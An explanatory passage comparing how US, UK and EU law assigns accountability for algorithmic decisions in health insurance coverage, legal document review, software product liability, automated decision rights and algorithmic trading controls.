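US law depends heavily on who makes the decision. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may not apply stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does, according to KFF. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told them that an algorithm may assist a coverage decision, but that the decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances. Lokken's family wanted a court to enforce something close to this, but the judge read the Medicare Act as leaving most of those questions to the federal system. In document review, a lawyer who wrongly certifies a search can face sanctions, though the *Schulte* decision shows that an opponent may be able to find out very little about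 the search beforehand. US courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate more decisions. People significantly affected must be able to learn about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene. These rights apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, so people could lose them when a reviewer approves everything, unless a regulator or court examines what the reviewer did. It is also unclear whether the UK's 1987 law on strict liability for defective products covers software supplied without a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 law.

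The duty to stop a faulty system is strongest in trading. Investment firms in the EU and UK must be able to cancel all of an algorithm's outstanding orders at once, and US brokers must block orders that breach their limits. These rules protect the market and its firms, but they don't entitle an investor on the other side of a bad trade to an explanation. In healthcare, a patient can often get an explanation or an appeal, but a faulty tool may stay in use for years while individual cases go through the courts.
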